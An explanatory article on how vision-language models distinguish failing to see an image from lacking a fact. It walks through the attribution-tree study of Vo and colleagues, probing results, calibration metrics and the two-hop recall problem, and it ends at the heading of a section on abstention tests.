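# How vision-language models report perceptual uncertainty and gaps in world knowledge

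## What "I cannot see this" and "I do not know this" mean for a model that reads images

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Search systems, educational tools, digital assistants and assistive technologies use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, and many of those questions require facts that a photograph cannot show. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of where an actor comes from and what a plant's natural habitat is. A model can get such a question wrong because it did not make out what was in the picture, or because it did but lacked the fact.

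A person would say "I cannot see this" in the first position and "I do not know this" in the second. The listener would respond to the first by taking another photograph and to the second by looking the fact up. Researchers who study uncertainty in VLMs ask whether the models represent this difference internally and whether their replies report it accurately.

### From pixels to an answer

Most current VLMs start with an image encoder, a neural network already trained on a large collection of pictures. The encoder cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and turns each one into a list of numbers. A small connecting network converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the same form as the tokens a language model uses for pieces of words. The language model then processes the visual tokens together with the question and writes the answer.

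Vision-language models compress an image considerably before passing it to the language model. In Google's Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), an image of 896 × 896 pixels becomes a 64 × 64 grid of patches, and the model averages the resulting 4,096 patch representations down to 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore stands for a block of 56 × 56 pixels, and a moth that spans a tenth of the picture's width covers an area smaller than three blocks. The encoder mixes information between patches before the averaging, so the loss is less severe than this arithmetic suggests, but fine wing markings may still disappear before the image reaches the language model. Qwen3-VL compresses less, according to Qwen (2025), the model team at Alibaba. It merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one token, lets the number of tokens vary with image size,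 and passes features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model.

Some models have no separate encoder and feed the patches straight into the language model. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, compared the two designs at matched sizes. They predict that encoder-free models will catch up at around 10²² arithmetic operations of training, about a thousandth of the amount used for a recent flagship model, but considerably later on captioning and reading text in images. A VLM can therefore work without the common design's clean division between a part that processes images and a part that stores knowledge.

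### A moth and five situations

Vo and colleagues illustrate a factual failure with a photograph of a Pale Tussock, a moth native to Asia and Europe. They asked a VLM where the insect was native to, and it answered the East Coast of North America. They then asked whether the insect was a Pale Tussock, and it said yes. The model passed the test of recognition, the step from seeing an object to identifying which person, place, species or thing it is, but gave the wrong range.

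Small changes to this example produce the other cases.

| Photograph | Question | What is lacking | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp; the model has learned the species and its range | Where is it native? | Nothing | Nothing |
| Blurred; the model has learned both | Where is it native? | Visual detail | A clearer photograph |
| Sharp; the model has not learned what the species looks like | Where is it native? | The name | Telling the model the name |
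| Sharp; the model recognises the species but has not learned its range | Where is it native? | The fact | A field guide entry |
| Sharp; the model has learned both | Where was this moth at noon yesterday? | Evidence | Nothing in this photograph |

Perceptual uncertainty is doubt about what the image shows. If a phone photo is so blurred that a moth appears only as a grey smear, a model has no sound basis for identifying the species, even if it has memorised the range of every moth in Europe.

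World-knowledge uncertainty is doubt about a fact that the image does not contain and the model would have to know already. It can arise even when the photograph is perfect. Zooming in on the wings of a Pale Tussock will not show where in Eurasia the moth lives, so a model that never learned its range has to get it from another source or decline to answer.

The question about noon yesterday is a case of missing evidence, because the answer must come from the image and the image does not contain it, however well the model sees it. A field guide would not help either, because the question is about one particular animal. Missing evidence is easy to confuse with perceptual uncertainty, since a sensible reply to both might begin "I can't tell from this photo", but here nothing in the frame is in doubt. Some missing evidence lies just outside the picture. For example, finding out whether a second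 moth is sitting on the underside of the leaf would take a second photograph rather than a sharper copy of the first.

Recognition involves both perception and world knowledge. A model may correctly describe a moth's furry forelegs and the grey bands on its wings but be unable to name the species, and so answer, "I see a moth clearly but cannot tell which." The image has all the detail an entomologist would need, but the model has not learned to link that appearance to a name. This link is knowledge about the world, though only a picture can call it up. Training data may explain such gaps. According to Qwen's report, real-world entities follow a long-tailed distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare, and the team sampled prominent entities heavily and rare ones in smaller proportions. An obscure moth might therefore appear in very few captioned pictures even if several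 texts in the training data state its range.

How much blur a viewer can tolerate also depends on how familiar the subject is. Someone who has seen a thousand Pale Tussock moths may recognise one in a blurred photograph, while a beginner needs a sharp one and may still fail. So no fixed degree of blur separates recognition failures caused by the photograph from those caused by a gap in learning. It is more workable to sort failures by which remedy fixes the answer, roughly as Vo and colleagues do. They repair the image, name the entity, supply the fact, or reword the question to include the name. Rewording helps when the model has the fact but does not produce it from the picture alone. In their tests of four open models, failures to recognise the entity and failures to produce the fact were both common.

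The definition of perceptual uncertainty covers both poor images and models that read good images poorly, and these need separate treatment. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, traced visual information through three VLMs on twelve benchmarks. They could decode the evidence for the correct answer from the middle layers of the language model, but that evidence had little effect on the output until the final layers. When they swapped internal states between examples, only the late states shifted the answer. They also blurred the images step by step, and a substantial share of the predictions never changed and were still marked correct.

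*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) finds a similar fault between the encoder and the output. The study took 83 samples on which Qwen3-VL's output had barely responded to changes in the image. For each of six VLMs, it trained a probe, a small classifier that tests what information a network's internal states carry, on the encoder. The probes distinguished altered images from unaltered ones with 72 to 79 percent accuracy. The share of samples on which the model's answer changed was 66 to 71 percentage points lower than the probe's accuracy. This shows that information can reach the encoder without reaching the output. If a model with this fault attributed its error to the photograph, the user would retake it needlessly. The result does not prove that the encoders had captured everything the questions required, because detecting a change in a picture is a much coarser task than distinguishing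 a Pale Tussock from its relatives.

### Why aleatoric and epistemic are a different pair

An older distinction in statistics separates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and cannot be reduced, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and can be reduced with more information. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but could look up the word in a dictionary.

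*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) helped popularize the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in work on images. It classifies sensor noise and motion noise as aleatoric, and uncertainty that enough data would remove as epistemic. By these definitions, the blurred moth is an aleatoric problem and the unknown range is an epistemic one, but the terms are not synonyms for "perceptual" and "factual".

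Perceptual uncertainty can be epistemic rather than aleatoric. When a model reads a good image poorly, its uncertainty is perceptual, but better training could remove it, which makes it epistemic. The blurred photograph is a less obvious example, because the uncertainty from its blur is irreducible only as long as nobody can take another picture. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the general point with two classes of objects that overlap when a learner measures one feature and separate once it measures a second. The uncertainty is aleatoric in the first setting and disappears in the other. A second photograph of the moth would add information in the same way as the second feature.

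Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, turns this into a proof. Suppose that a fair coin has been tossed out of sight, with result J. In setting 0, every observation is a fresh coin toss unrelated to J. In setting 1, every observation equals J. All the training data come from setting 0, and the learner has to predict an observation Y in setting 1. The standard decomposition is

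total uncertainty H(Y) = aleatoric part H(Y | J) + epistemic part I(J; Y),

where H measures uncertainty in bits and I measures how much J and Y reveal about each other. Here the total is one bit. Anyone who knew J would have no uncertainty left, so the aleatoric part is zero and the whole bit is epistemic. Yet no quantity of training data reduces it, because setting 0 carries no information about J, while a single observation in setting 1 removes it entirely. Young concludes that reducibility belongs to an uncertainty together with a way of acquiring data. The moth under the leaf has much the same structure. A million photographs of other leaves would show at best how often moths sit there, and one look under this leaf would answer the question.

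Researchers define epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty loosely, so they classify the same cases differently. *Certainly Uncertain* (Chandu, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts both outside knowledge and details missing from the image as epistemic, whereas *FUSE* (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) treats ambiguity in the input as aleatoric and the model's weak knowledge as epistemic. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) finds contradictions between definitions even in toy problems. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two, that an event is certain to happen or that it is certain not to. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum under some definitions, which measure how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, but near zero under others, which measure how many hypotheses remain. The paper also cites experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations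 between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice they carried nearly the same information.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes the source of an uncertainty from its reducibility, so uncertainty from any given source may or may not be reducible. "Perceptual" and "factual" describe the source, meaning where doubt arises between image and answer. "Aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe whether the uncertainty can be reduced. For a VLM in conversation, that depends on what the user can provide, and Kirchhof and colleagues note that a model can make a seemingly irreducible ambiguity reducible by asking a question. They argue that models should give a number for their uncertainty and also explain why they are uncertain and what information would help.

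### What a single number leaves out

A simplified calculation shows the problem with giving only a number. Suppose the chance of a right answer is the chance of seeing correctly, which here includes recognising the species, multiplied by the chance of knowing the fact once the species is clear.

For a blurred photograph of a familiar moth, a model might have a 0.5 chance of seeing the moth correctly and a 0.9 chance of knowing its range, which multiply to 0.45. For a sharp photograph of a moth with an obscure range, the two values might be reversed, and the product would still be 0.45. A model that reported 45 percent confidence would be exactly right in both cases.

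If the user takes a better photograph that raises the chance of seeing correctly to 0.95, the chance of a right answer rises to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 in the blurred case, but only to 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 in the sharp case. If the user instead supplies a field guide entry that raises the chance of knowing the fact to 0.95, the chance of a right answer becomes 0.475 for the blurred photograph and 0.855 for the sharp one. The user cannot tell from the figure of 45 percent which remedy to try.

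The calculation assumes that any failure along the way produces a wrong answer, which is too strict, since a model that mistakes one European moth for another may still correctly answer "Europe". If a failed chain still yields a correct answer one time in five, both cases start at 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the better photograph raises them to about 0.88 and 0.58, so it still helps one case much more than the other.

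Zhang and Carlone's system estimates uncertainty in the input and variability in the model's responses separately, then combines them into one score meant to predict whether the answer is correct. The combined score is a reasonable way to decide whether to trust an answer, but the separate estimates would be more useful for deciding what to do about a doubtful one.

### Calibration, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC

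Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a calibrated model states 70 percent confidence on a hundred answers, about seventy of them are right. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better. They group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size.

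Take ten questions about moths, six of which a model answers correctly, and three ways in which it might state its confidence.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 on every answer | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on five answers, all right; 0.3 on the other five, one right | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.92 |

A constant confidence of 0.6 exactly matches the 60 percent accuracy, so its ECE is zero, but it doesn't help the user tell the six right answers from the four wrong ones. The varied confidences in the last row separate them well but have a worse ECE of 0.1, because confidence differs from accuracy by 0.1 in both groups (0.9 against 1.0, and 0.3 against 0.2).

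*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) makes the same observation more generally, noting that a constant forecast equal to the average outcome is calibrated by definition. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) adds that on a finite sample this constant can even achieve a lower ECE than a forecaster who truthfully reports the correct probability for each case. ECE can also jump when the forecasts barely change. If a model gives one right answer and one wrong one, both with a confidence of 0.5, the ECE is zero. If the confidences become 0.51 for the right answer and 0.49 for the wrong one, and each value is treated as its own group, the ECE rises to 0.49, although the forecasts have, if anything, improved. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) uses a similar example to show that ECE is discontinuous. Wider groups hide the jump, but the result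 then depends on where the researcher draws the boundaries.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better here too. For the constant 0.6, the score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), following a definition from 1968, explains that such a rule gives forecasters their best expected score only when they report their true judgment. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating right answers from wrong ones, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. For the varied confidences, this gives 0.01 − 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.09. The constant 0.6 has no penalty and no reward, so its score is just the accuracy term, 0.24.

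AUROC measures only how well scores separate positive cases from negative ones. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs. In the last row of the table, the right answer has the higher confidence in 20 pairs and ties in 4, so the AUROC is 22 / 24, or about 0.92. AUROC ignores the overall level of confidence. Halving every confidence value in that row leaves the AUROC at 0.92 but triples the ECE to 0.30.

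All three measures, used this way, compare confidence with whether the answer was right. A model that states 45 percent for both the blurred familiar moth and the sharp obscure one can therefore be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the two cases. To test whether it distinguishes them, researchers need to label each failure by its cause. They can then compute an AUROC with blurred cases as the positives and unknown facts as the negatives. A score for perceptual doubt that ranks the blurred case higher in nine pairs out of ten gets 0.9, while a constant 45 percent gets 0.5.

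## Where an answer fails between the image and the fact

To sort failures by their source, Vo and colleagues question the model again under changed conditions. They check whether it recognises the entity, whether it still does when they degrade the image, whether it answers the factual question, and, if it does not, whether naming the entity in the question helps. They call the sequence an attribution tree because each result determines the next test. The source assigned to a failure applies only to the model tested, since one model may recognise a moth that another does not.

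### Questions that need the picture

The questions come from two collections. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) introduced the first, PopVQA, in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*. It contains questions about celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos. They chose entities whose pages get many views, so that models would probably have learned something about them. The other collection uses photographs from the nature site iNaturalist, with questions about plant and animal species, such as how tall a sweet cherry tree grows.

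Vo and colleagues sampled 6,300 questions from PopVQA and 4,400 from iNaturalist. They removed yes-or-no questions and questions that offer a choice of answers, then replaced each picture with a white canvas and dropped every question that any of their models still answered correctly. That left 4,863 questions from PopVQA and 2,116 from iNaturalist. The filter removes questions that a model can guess from the wording. But a lucky guess by one model removes a question for all of them, so the remaining questions are harder than those models get in ordinary use.

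The tests covered four open models: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B. All are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

### Four tests and five outcomes

The recognition check consists of four yes-or-no questions. For the Pale Tussock, the model must answer yes when asked whether the insect is a Pale Tussock, and no when asked the same question with each of three other insects' names. A model that always says yes fails, and one that guesses at random passes one time in sixteen. Vo and colleagues first asked for the name directly, but found the replies hard to grade because a model may give an alias, a partial name or a broader category.

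This check is easier than naming the entity because the model is given the correct name and only has to match it to the picture. The researchers pick the wrong names at random from the same broad group, so a model that can tell a moth from a grasshopper will often pass. The paper acknowledges that a model may pass without identifying the entity precisely enough to answer the factual question.

The second test degrades pictures that passed the first. It has four levels, each combining blur, random noise, JPEG compression and a reduction in resolution. The mildest level shrinks the picture to 75 percent of its size before enlarging it again, and the harshest shrinks it to 40 percent. After each level the researchers repeat the question with the true name, and keep the first version on which the model stops recognising the entity. If the model still recognises the entity after all four levels,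 they do not use the picture as an example of this failure.

For recognised entities in clean pictures, the third test is the original factual question. A text-only language model grades the reply against the reference answers. If the reply is wrong, the fourth test repeats the question with the entity's name included. For example, "What area is this insect native to?" becomes a question about the Pale Tussock. The picture is still shown, but the vision-language model no longer has to identify the entity from it.

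The table gives the five outcomes, with the range of each share across the four models.

| Outcome | What the model did | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | Failed the recognition check on a clean picture | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Visual-evidence failure | Recognised the entity, then lost it when the picture got worse | Not counted | Not counted |
| Success | Recognised the entity and answered correctly | At most 34.9% | At most 20.8% |
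| Unrecallable fact | Recognised the entity, but answered correctly only with the name in the question | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Unknown fact | Recognised the entity and answered wrongly with and without the name | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |

Vo and colleagues leave visual-evidence failures out of the shares because they created all of those failures deliberately, so the figures don't measure how often real users' photographs are too poor. On clean pictures, the largest group of failures occurred when models recognized what was in the picture but did not give the correct fact about it.

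Newer models give very different results. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four VLMs that reason at length before answering, including Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 12B, on 1,257 questions from ViQuAE, a similar collection. A language model read the reasoning behind each wrong answer and judged that the VLM had misidentified the entity in 76.3 percent of the errors. The VLMs answered correctly in 84.9 percent of those cases when the researchers gave them the entity's name instead of the picture. So in about 65 percent of all errors, the model could answer the question but had misidentified the entity.

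Some of this disagreement may come from differences in the models and questions, but part of it comes from how recognition is defined. Suppose a model doesn't come up with the name "Pale Tussock" while answering, but confirms it when given the name. Vo and colleagues count the entity as recognised and attribute the error to factual knowledge. Min and colleagues would count it as a recognition failure. Neither set of error shares can settle whether VLMs fail mostly at recognition or at factual knowledge, because the shares depend on how much help the recognition test gives.

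### Reading a PR-AUC

Vo and colleagues next tested whether they could predict the outcome from a model's internal states. They trained a separate probe for each branch of the tree, using states recorded after the model had processed the picture and the question but before it began its answer.

PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the probes perform. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, and recall is the share of positive cases that are flagged. Loosening the threshold for flagging usually raises recall and lowers precision, and PR-AUC summarises this trade-off across all thresholds.

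Suppose a test set has ten photographs of moths, of which three are blurred and seven are sharp but show species the model has never learned. A probe for blur ranks the blurred ones first, second and fifth. Precision is then 1/1 at the first blurred photograph, 2/2 at the second and 3/5 at the third. The average of these, 0.87, is a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve.

A PR-AUC means little without its baseline, the score of a random ranking. On a large sample with the same mix, that baseline would be about 0.3, because it equals the share of positives, as Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. The baseline for AUROC is 0.5 whatever the mix. If each sharp photograph appeared ten times, the third blurred one would come after twenty sharp ones, precision there would drop to 3/23, and the PR-AUC would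 fall to 0.71, while the AUROC would stay at 0.90.

The next table gives scores averaged over the four models and multiplied by 100. Output confidence here is a standard score computed from the probabilities the model assigns to its own answer.

| Decision | Best probe | Output confidence | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the entity recognised? | 86.7 | 77.2 | 74.5 |
| Degraded picture or unknown entity? | 97.0 | 33.2 | 31.4 |
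| Right or wrong answer after recognition? | 62.7 | 30.0 | 29.6 |
| Unknown or unrecallable fact? | 53.5 | 47.9 | 49.8 |

The best probe for the two decisions about the image reads the hidden state at the last visual token. The best probe for the two decisions about facts reads the last eight tokens of the prompt, just before the model's answer begins. On degraded pictures, the visual-token probe scores about 97.0 and the next best scores 67.6. The separation also holds for new subjects, with a probe trained only on PopVQA scoring 84.9 on the plants and animals of iNaturalist.

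Output confidence barely beats chance at telling a degraded picture from an unknown entity, which is not a defect because both should produce low confidence. However, it was also almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones on these questions, which is more troubling. It scored 30.0 against a baseline of 29.6, while the states before the answer scored 62.7.

The probes could barely distinguish facts the model lacked from facts it had but could not recall. Vo and colleagues call the signal weak, and the probes' score fell to 50.8 across datasets.

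Two of the baselines, however, do not fit the description of the data. The researchers cut the number of degraded pictures to match the number of unknown entities, so the random score for that decision should be 50, but it is 31.4. They describe no such balancing for the two kinds of factual failure, and their reported shares put unrecallable facts at little more than a third of the total at most, yet the random score is 49.8. The visual-token probe scores only 33.2 on this second decision, which is oddly low for two classes of equal size. If the true baseline is nearer 30, the factual signal is stronger than it looks. The 97.0 is far above either value.

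### Does 97.0 show awareness of not seeing?

Every picture in the degraded class had been artificially corrupted, while every picture in the unknown-entity class was clean. A probe could therefore score very well just by detecting the corruption, without any information about whether the model could still make out the moth.

Image encoders retain that kind of trace. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the outputs of 47 frozen encoders to recover how an image had been processed. Many VLMs build on encoders trained to match pictures with text. With encoders of this type, the classifiers could exceed 80 percent accuracy in identifying the degree of JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing. Chance was 17 percent for compression and 33 percent for the other two. Many of these changes are too slight for a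 person to notice. The corruption in the attribution tree includes heavy compression and resizing, so it should be much easier to detect.

A fairer test would hold the corruption nearly constant. The tree already produces suitable pairs, because for many pictures the model recognises the entity in one version but not in another that is one level more corrupted. A probe that separated those two versions would be tracking the loss of recognition. Adding blurred pictures of unknown entities would also help, since neither class contains any. The score of 86.7 on the recognition decision seems to come closer to such a test, but the unrecognised pictures include the degraded ones, so corruption may account for part of that score too.

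Evidence from ordinary photographs suggests that the signal also exists without artificial blur. *Lost in Read-out* (2026) trained probes to predict how people had rated the quality of pictures in the KonIQ collection. In three models, the best probes on the image encoder had a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.92 with the human ratings, compared with only 0.62 to 0.80 for the models' own answers to a question about quality. However, general quality ratings don't measure whether a picture has enough detail to answer a particular question. A moth's markings may all be visible in a grainy photograph but too small to make out in a beautiful one.

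A signal inside the model also may not affect the reply. In the blurring experiment by Zhou and colleagues, between 28.7 and 48.1 percent of answers, depending on the model, stayed the same at every blur level. Even when outlines were indistinguishable, the models did not consistently decline to answer or say that the image was unreadable. For the 97.0 to count as awareness, the signal should follow the loss of the relevant detail and change what the model tells the user. The experiment establishes that the visual tokens carry information about degradation, which an engineer could use to trigger a warning, but this falls well short of showing that the model notices it cannot see.

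### Repairs carried out by GPT-5

Vo and colleagues used their probes to predict the most likely outcome for each question, then chose a repair to match. OpenAI's GPT-5 carried out the repair, and the original VLM answered again.

- For a predicted visual-evidence failure, GPT-5 generated a clearer version of the picture.
- For an unknown entity, it named the entity and described it in a sentence or two.
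- For an unrecallable fact, it put into the question the name that the VLM itself had given.
- For an unknown fact, it supplied one to three short facts about the entity the VLM had named.

Accuracy rose in all eight combinations of model and dataset. The smallest gain was 30.8 percentage points, for Qwen2.5-VL on PopVQA (from 31.5 to 62.3 percent), and the largest was 39.3 points, for Qwen3-VL on iNaturalist (from 6.3 to 45.6 percent). In most combinations, supplying facts contributed the largest share of the gain.

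GPT-5 is a much stronger model than the four it was helping, and some of its repairs come close to giving the answer. If the question is where an insect lives, a fact chosen for its relevance will often include the place, and a short description of an unfamiliar insect may too ("a moth native to Europe and Asia"). Even the repaired picture may contain outside knowledge, because a model that sharpens a blurry moth has to fill in the wing markings from what it has learned about moths.

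The comparison covers only accuracy before and after the repairs. Without a condition that supplies facts from GPT-5 for every question, or one that assigns repairs at random, it cannot show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right repair. That choice may matter less than the scheme implies. Supplying a fact helps whether the model never learned it or could not retrieve it, so mistaking an unrecallable fact for an unknown one does little harm. Rewriting the question helps only if the model has learned the fact. Supplying facts for every factual failure might therefore work nearly as well as choosing between the repairs, though it would require more facts from GPT-5.

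Rewriting the question is the most informative of the four repairs. GPT-5 received no image at this step and was instructed not to add facts, so a right answer had to come from the VLM's own knowledge.

### The two-hop problem

A model can recognise the Pale Tussock in a picture and have learned its range, yet still fail to say where the insect in the picture lives. Researchers call this the two-hop problem, because the answer takes one step from picture to entity and another from entity to fact. Earlier work reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found the same problem in text-only language models, which can fail a question that chains two facts even when they answer both parts correctly.

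Cohen and colleagues asked each model to name the subject of a picture and kept only the entities it named correctly. They then asked factual questions about those entities in two forms, one with the name and one with only the picture. LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 45.3 percent correctly with the name and 27.6 percent with the picture. Across five models, accuracy fell by between 4.3 points for Qwen2-VL and 17.7 points for LLaVA when the picture replaced the name. When the question was about a spouse or a parent, a common mistake was to name the person in the picture, as if the model had identified that person but had not gone on to retrieve the relative's name.

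Pictures sometimes made the answer easier to guess. For example, if a player is wearing a French national team shirt, "French" is an easy guess for a question about language. Such clues make the measured drop smaller, so the true difficulty may be larger than the figures show for some entities.

Cohen and colleagues used activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of a model into another, to find out when a picture influences the answer. They showed LLaVA one entity, such as LeBron James, and partway through replaced the states at the visual tokens with those from a run on something else, such as the Spotify logo. After swaps at layer 14 or earlier, the model always named the replacement. From about layer 20 of 32, it named the original more often than the replacement, and after layer 25 the swap had little effect. The decisive information therefore left the visual tokens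 around and after the middle of the network, so few layers remained for finding a fact.

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) adds detail to this account. In a text-only model, early layers retrieve facts at the position of the entity's name, but a picture provides no such name. In the LLaVA models, the entity's identity became readable from the question's tokens only in the middle and late layers, after the early layers that retrieve facts. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, it was readable throughout the layers.

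Their accuracy measurements show the same division. They tested fourteen VLMs, each on 1,000 questions about entities it had correctly identified, and compared each VLM's accuracy with that of its underlying language model. Where no separate language model exists, they compared the VLM's accuracy on pictures with its own accuracy on text. Eleven of the fourteen did worse with pictures. LLaVA-MORE 8B scored 23 percent, compared with 41 percent for its language model, while Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 28 percent against 30 and Gemma 3 12B scored 40 percent both ways. The researchers suspect that Qwen and Gemma lost little or no accuracy because they had far more training on pictures and text together.

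Venhoff and colleagues tested the cause directly, using questions that the language model answered correctly and the LLaVA model did not. They copied the language model's early-layer outputs for the entity's name into the LLaVA model, which recovered 35 percent of the lost answers on average. Copying the same outputs to random positions recovered 16 percent, so about 19 points depend on the right position. These results are good evidence that the missing early step matters, but most of the lost answers were not recovered.

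Late recognition cannot fully explain the drop. Cohen and colleagues split entities by whether two LLaVA variants could identify them from visual tokens frozen in the first five layers. If late recognition were the only obstacle, the drop should shrink for the entities recognised early. It was slightly larger for them than for the other entities, at 18.2 against 15.4 points in one model and 18.3 against 17.0 in the other. The two findings are compatible if the visual tokens can hold an identity early on without passing it to the question tokens, where Venhoff and colleagues looked for it.

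In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap. They kept a question only if the model could identify the entity in the picture, could answer when given both the picture and the name, and could not answer from an uninformative image. Average accuracy was 84.7 percent when the question named the entity and 42.1 percent when the model had only the picture. The gap was widest for handwritten digits, where the question was simple arithmetic. Models were right 98.7 percent of the time when given the digit in text but 31.3 percent when given a picture of it, although they had already shown that they could read it.

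Selection accounts for some of that difference. The test included only questions the model could answer when given the name, which favours the named version. Cohen and colleagues selected on recognition alone and found much smaller drops. Still, a failure rate of more than two thirds on adding a number to a digit is hard to attribute to selection.

Ashok and colleagues also trained probes on LLaVA to predict these failures. The probes were right in 92.6 to 99.3 percent of cases on four datasets, where always guessing the more common outcome gives 52.8 to 81.5 percent. These results are compatible with the near-chance 53.5 from the attribution tree because the two probes make different distinctions. The model had already produced every fact in Ashok and colleagues' main experiment, so their probe only had to predict whether the model would produce a fact it knew, not whether it knew the fact.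 On OKVQA, a general set of visual questions without that guarantee, accuracy fell to 64.3 percent against a baseline of 51.3.

### Models that are better at joining the two

Reasoning in words can get around the problem, because writing the entity's name turns the picture into text. When Venhoff and colleagues told models to reason step by step, Pixtral Large (124 billion parameters) rose from 56 to 71 percent, one point below its language model under the same instruction. LLaVA-1.5 13B rose from 28 to 37 percent, while the smallest LLaVA did not improve.

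In recent models, the gap between answering from a name and answering from a picture seems small when most errors come from missing facts. *GraphSeer* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 27B could name the entity for 35 and 47 percent of the questions in two benchmarks but answered only 6 and 11 percent from the photograph. With the entity named, it still answered no more than 8 and 14 percent. The gap is wider in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), where accuracy on factual questions fell by roughly 8 to 28 points when a picture replaced the name, with the largest fall in GPT-5.2. These falls probably combine failures to recognise the subject with failures to use what the model knew about it. Larger models do not obviously close the gap, since going from the 4B to the 32B version of Qwen3-VL added 21 points on describing cultural concepts in text but fewer than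 2 on recognising them in pictures.

These results also cast some doubt on the label "unrecallable fact". Gemma 3 12B lost no accuracy overall in the comparison by Venhoff and colleagues, yet at least 13 percent of its questions fell under that label in the attribution tree. Both can be true if naming the entity corrects some answers and makes about as many others wrong. The tree records only the corrections, because it includes the named question only after a failure. Some of those corrections may not be due to the name, since any change of wording turns a few wrong answers into right ones. A paraphrase that still left the entity unnamed would have shown how many answers rewording alone corrects.

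### A fact that is stored but out of reach

A model may recognise a moth in a photograph as a Pale Tussock and have learned the species' range, but fail to connect the two when asked where the moth lives. Both "I cannot see this" and "I do not know this" would then be wrong. Either reply could lead the user to look for a better photograph or a field guide, when including the name "Pale Tussock" in the question would help.

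The same kind of failure can occur a step earlier. Min and colleagues used pictures that a model had identified correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, which showed that it had the necessary knowledge. They then inserted one distinctive detail, such as the keys that mark Saint Peter in a painting, into a line of reasoning that had gone wrong. This raised correct identifications by 13.3 points, while inserting a general description of the picture raised them by 2.1. A model that answers "I don't recognise this" may therefore have learned the name but failed to retrieve it.

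Failing the named question also doesn't prove that the fact is missing. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested text-only recall of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could produce it when given the passage that preceded it, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly. The four VLMs in the attribution tree are much smaller and have probably stored less, but their "unknown facts" are facts that a model failed to give under two wordings, and Vo and colleagues state that the label does not prove the fact is absent.

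So a model's "I do not know this" can mean either that it never learned the fact or that it cannot retrieve it at the moment. If the internal signal that separates these cases is as weak as the published baseline implies, the model has little basis for reporting which one applies. However, it can name the entity and then restate the question in words, which takes a little more computation and no outside help. This resolves many of the cases in which the model had learned the fact but could not retrieve it.

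The danger is that the model misidentifies the moth and then answers confidently about the wrong species. A reply such as "I take this to be a Pale Tussock, but I can't recall where it lives" guards against that better than either stock phrase, because the user can check the name and look up the range separately.

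## Tests of abstention when the image is insufficient

Every question in the attribution tree had a right answer, so a model gained nothing by declining. People also ask questions that can't be answered from their photographs, and a model should decline those. Abstention means declining to answer, with or without giving a reason. Tests of abstention usually mix unanswerable questions with answerable ones and check whether a model treats them differently.

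Most researchers build these tests by taking an answerable question and changing the image, the wording or the answer choices so that it can no longer be answered. A model may detect one kind of change and miss another, so its score is hard to interpret without knowing how the questions were made.

### Blind photographers, absurd questions and thresholds

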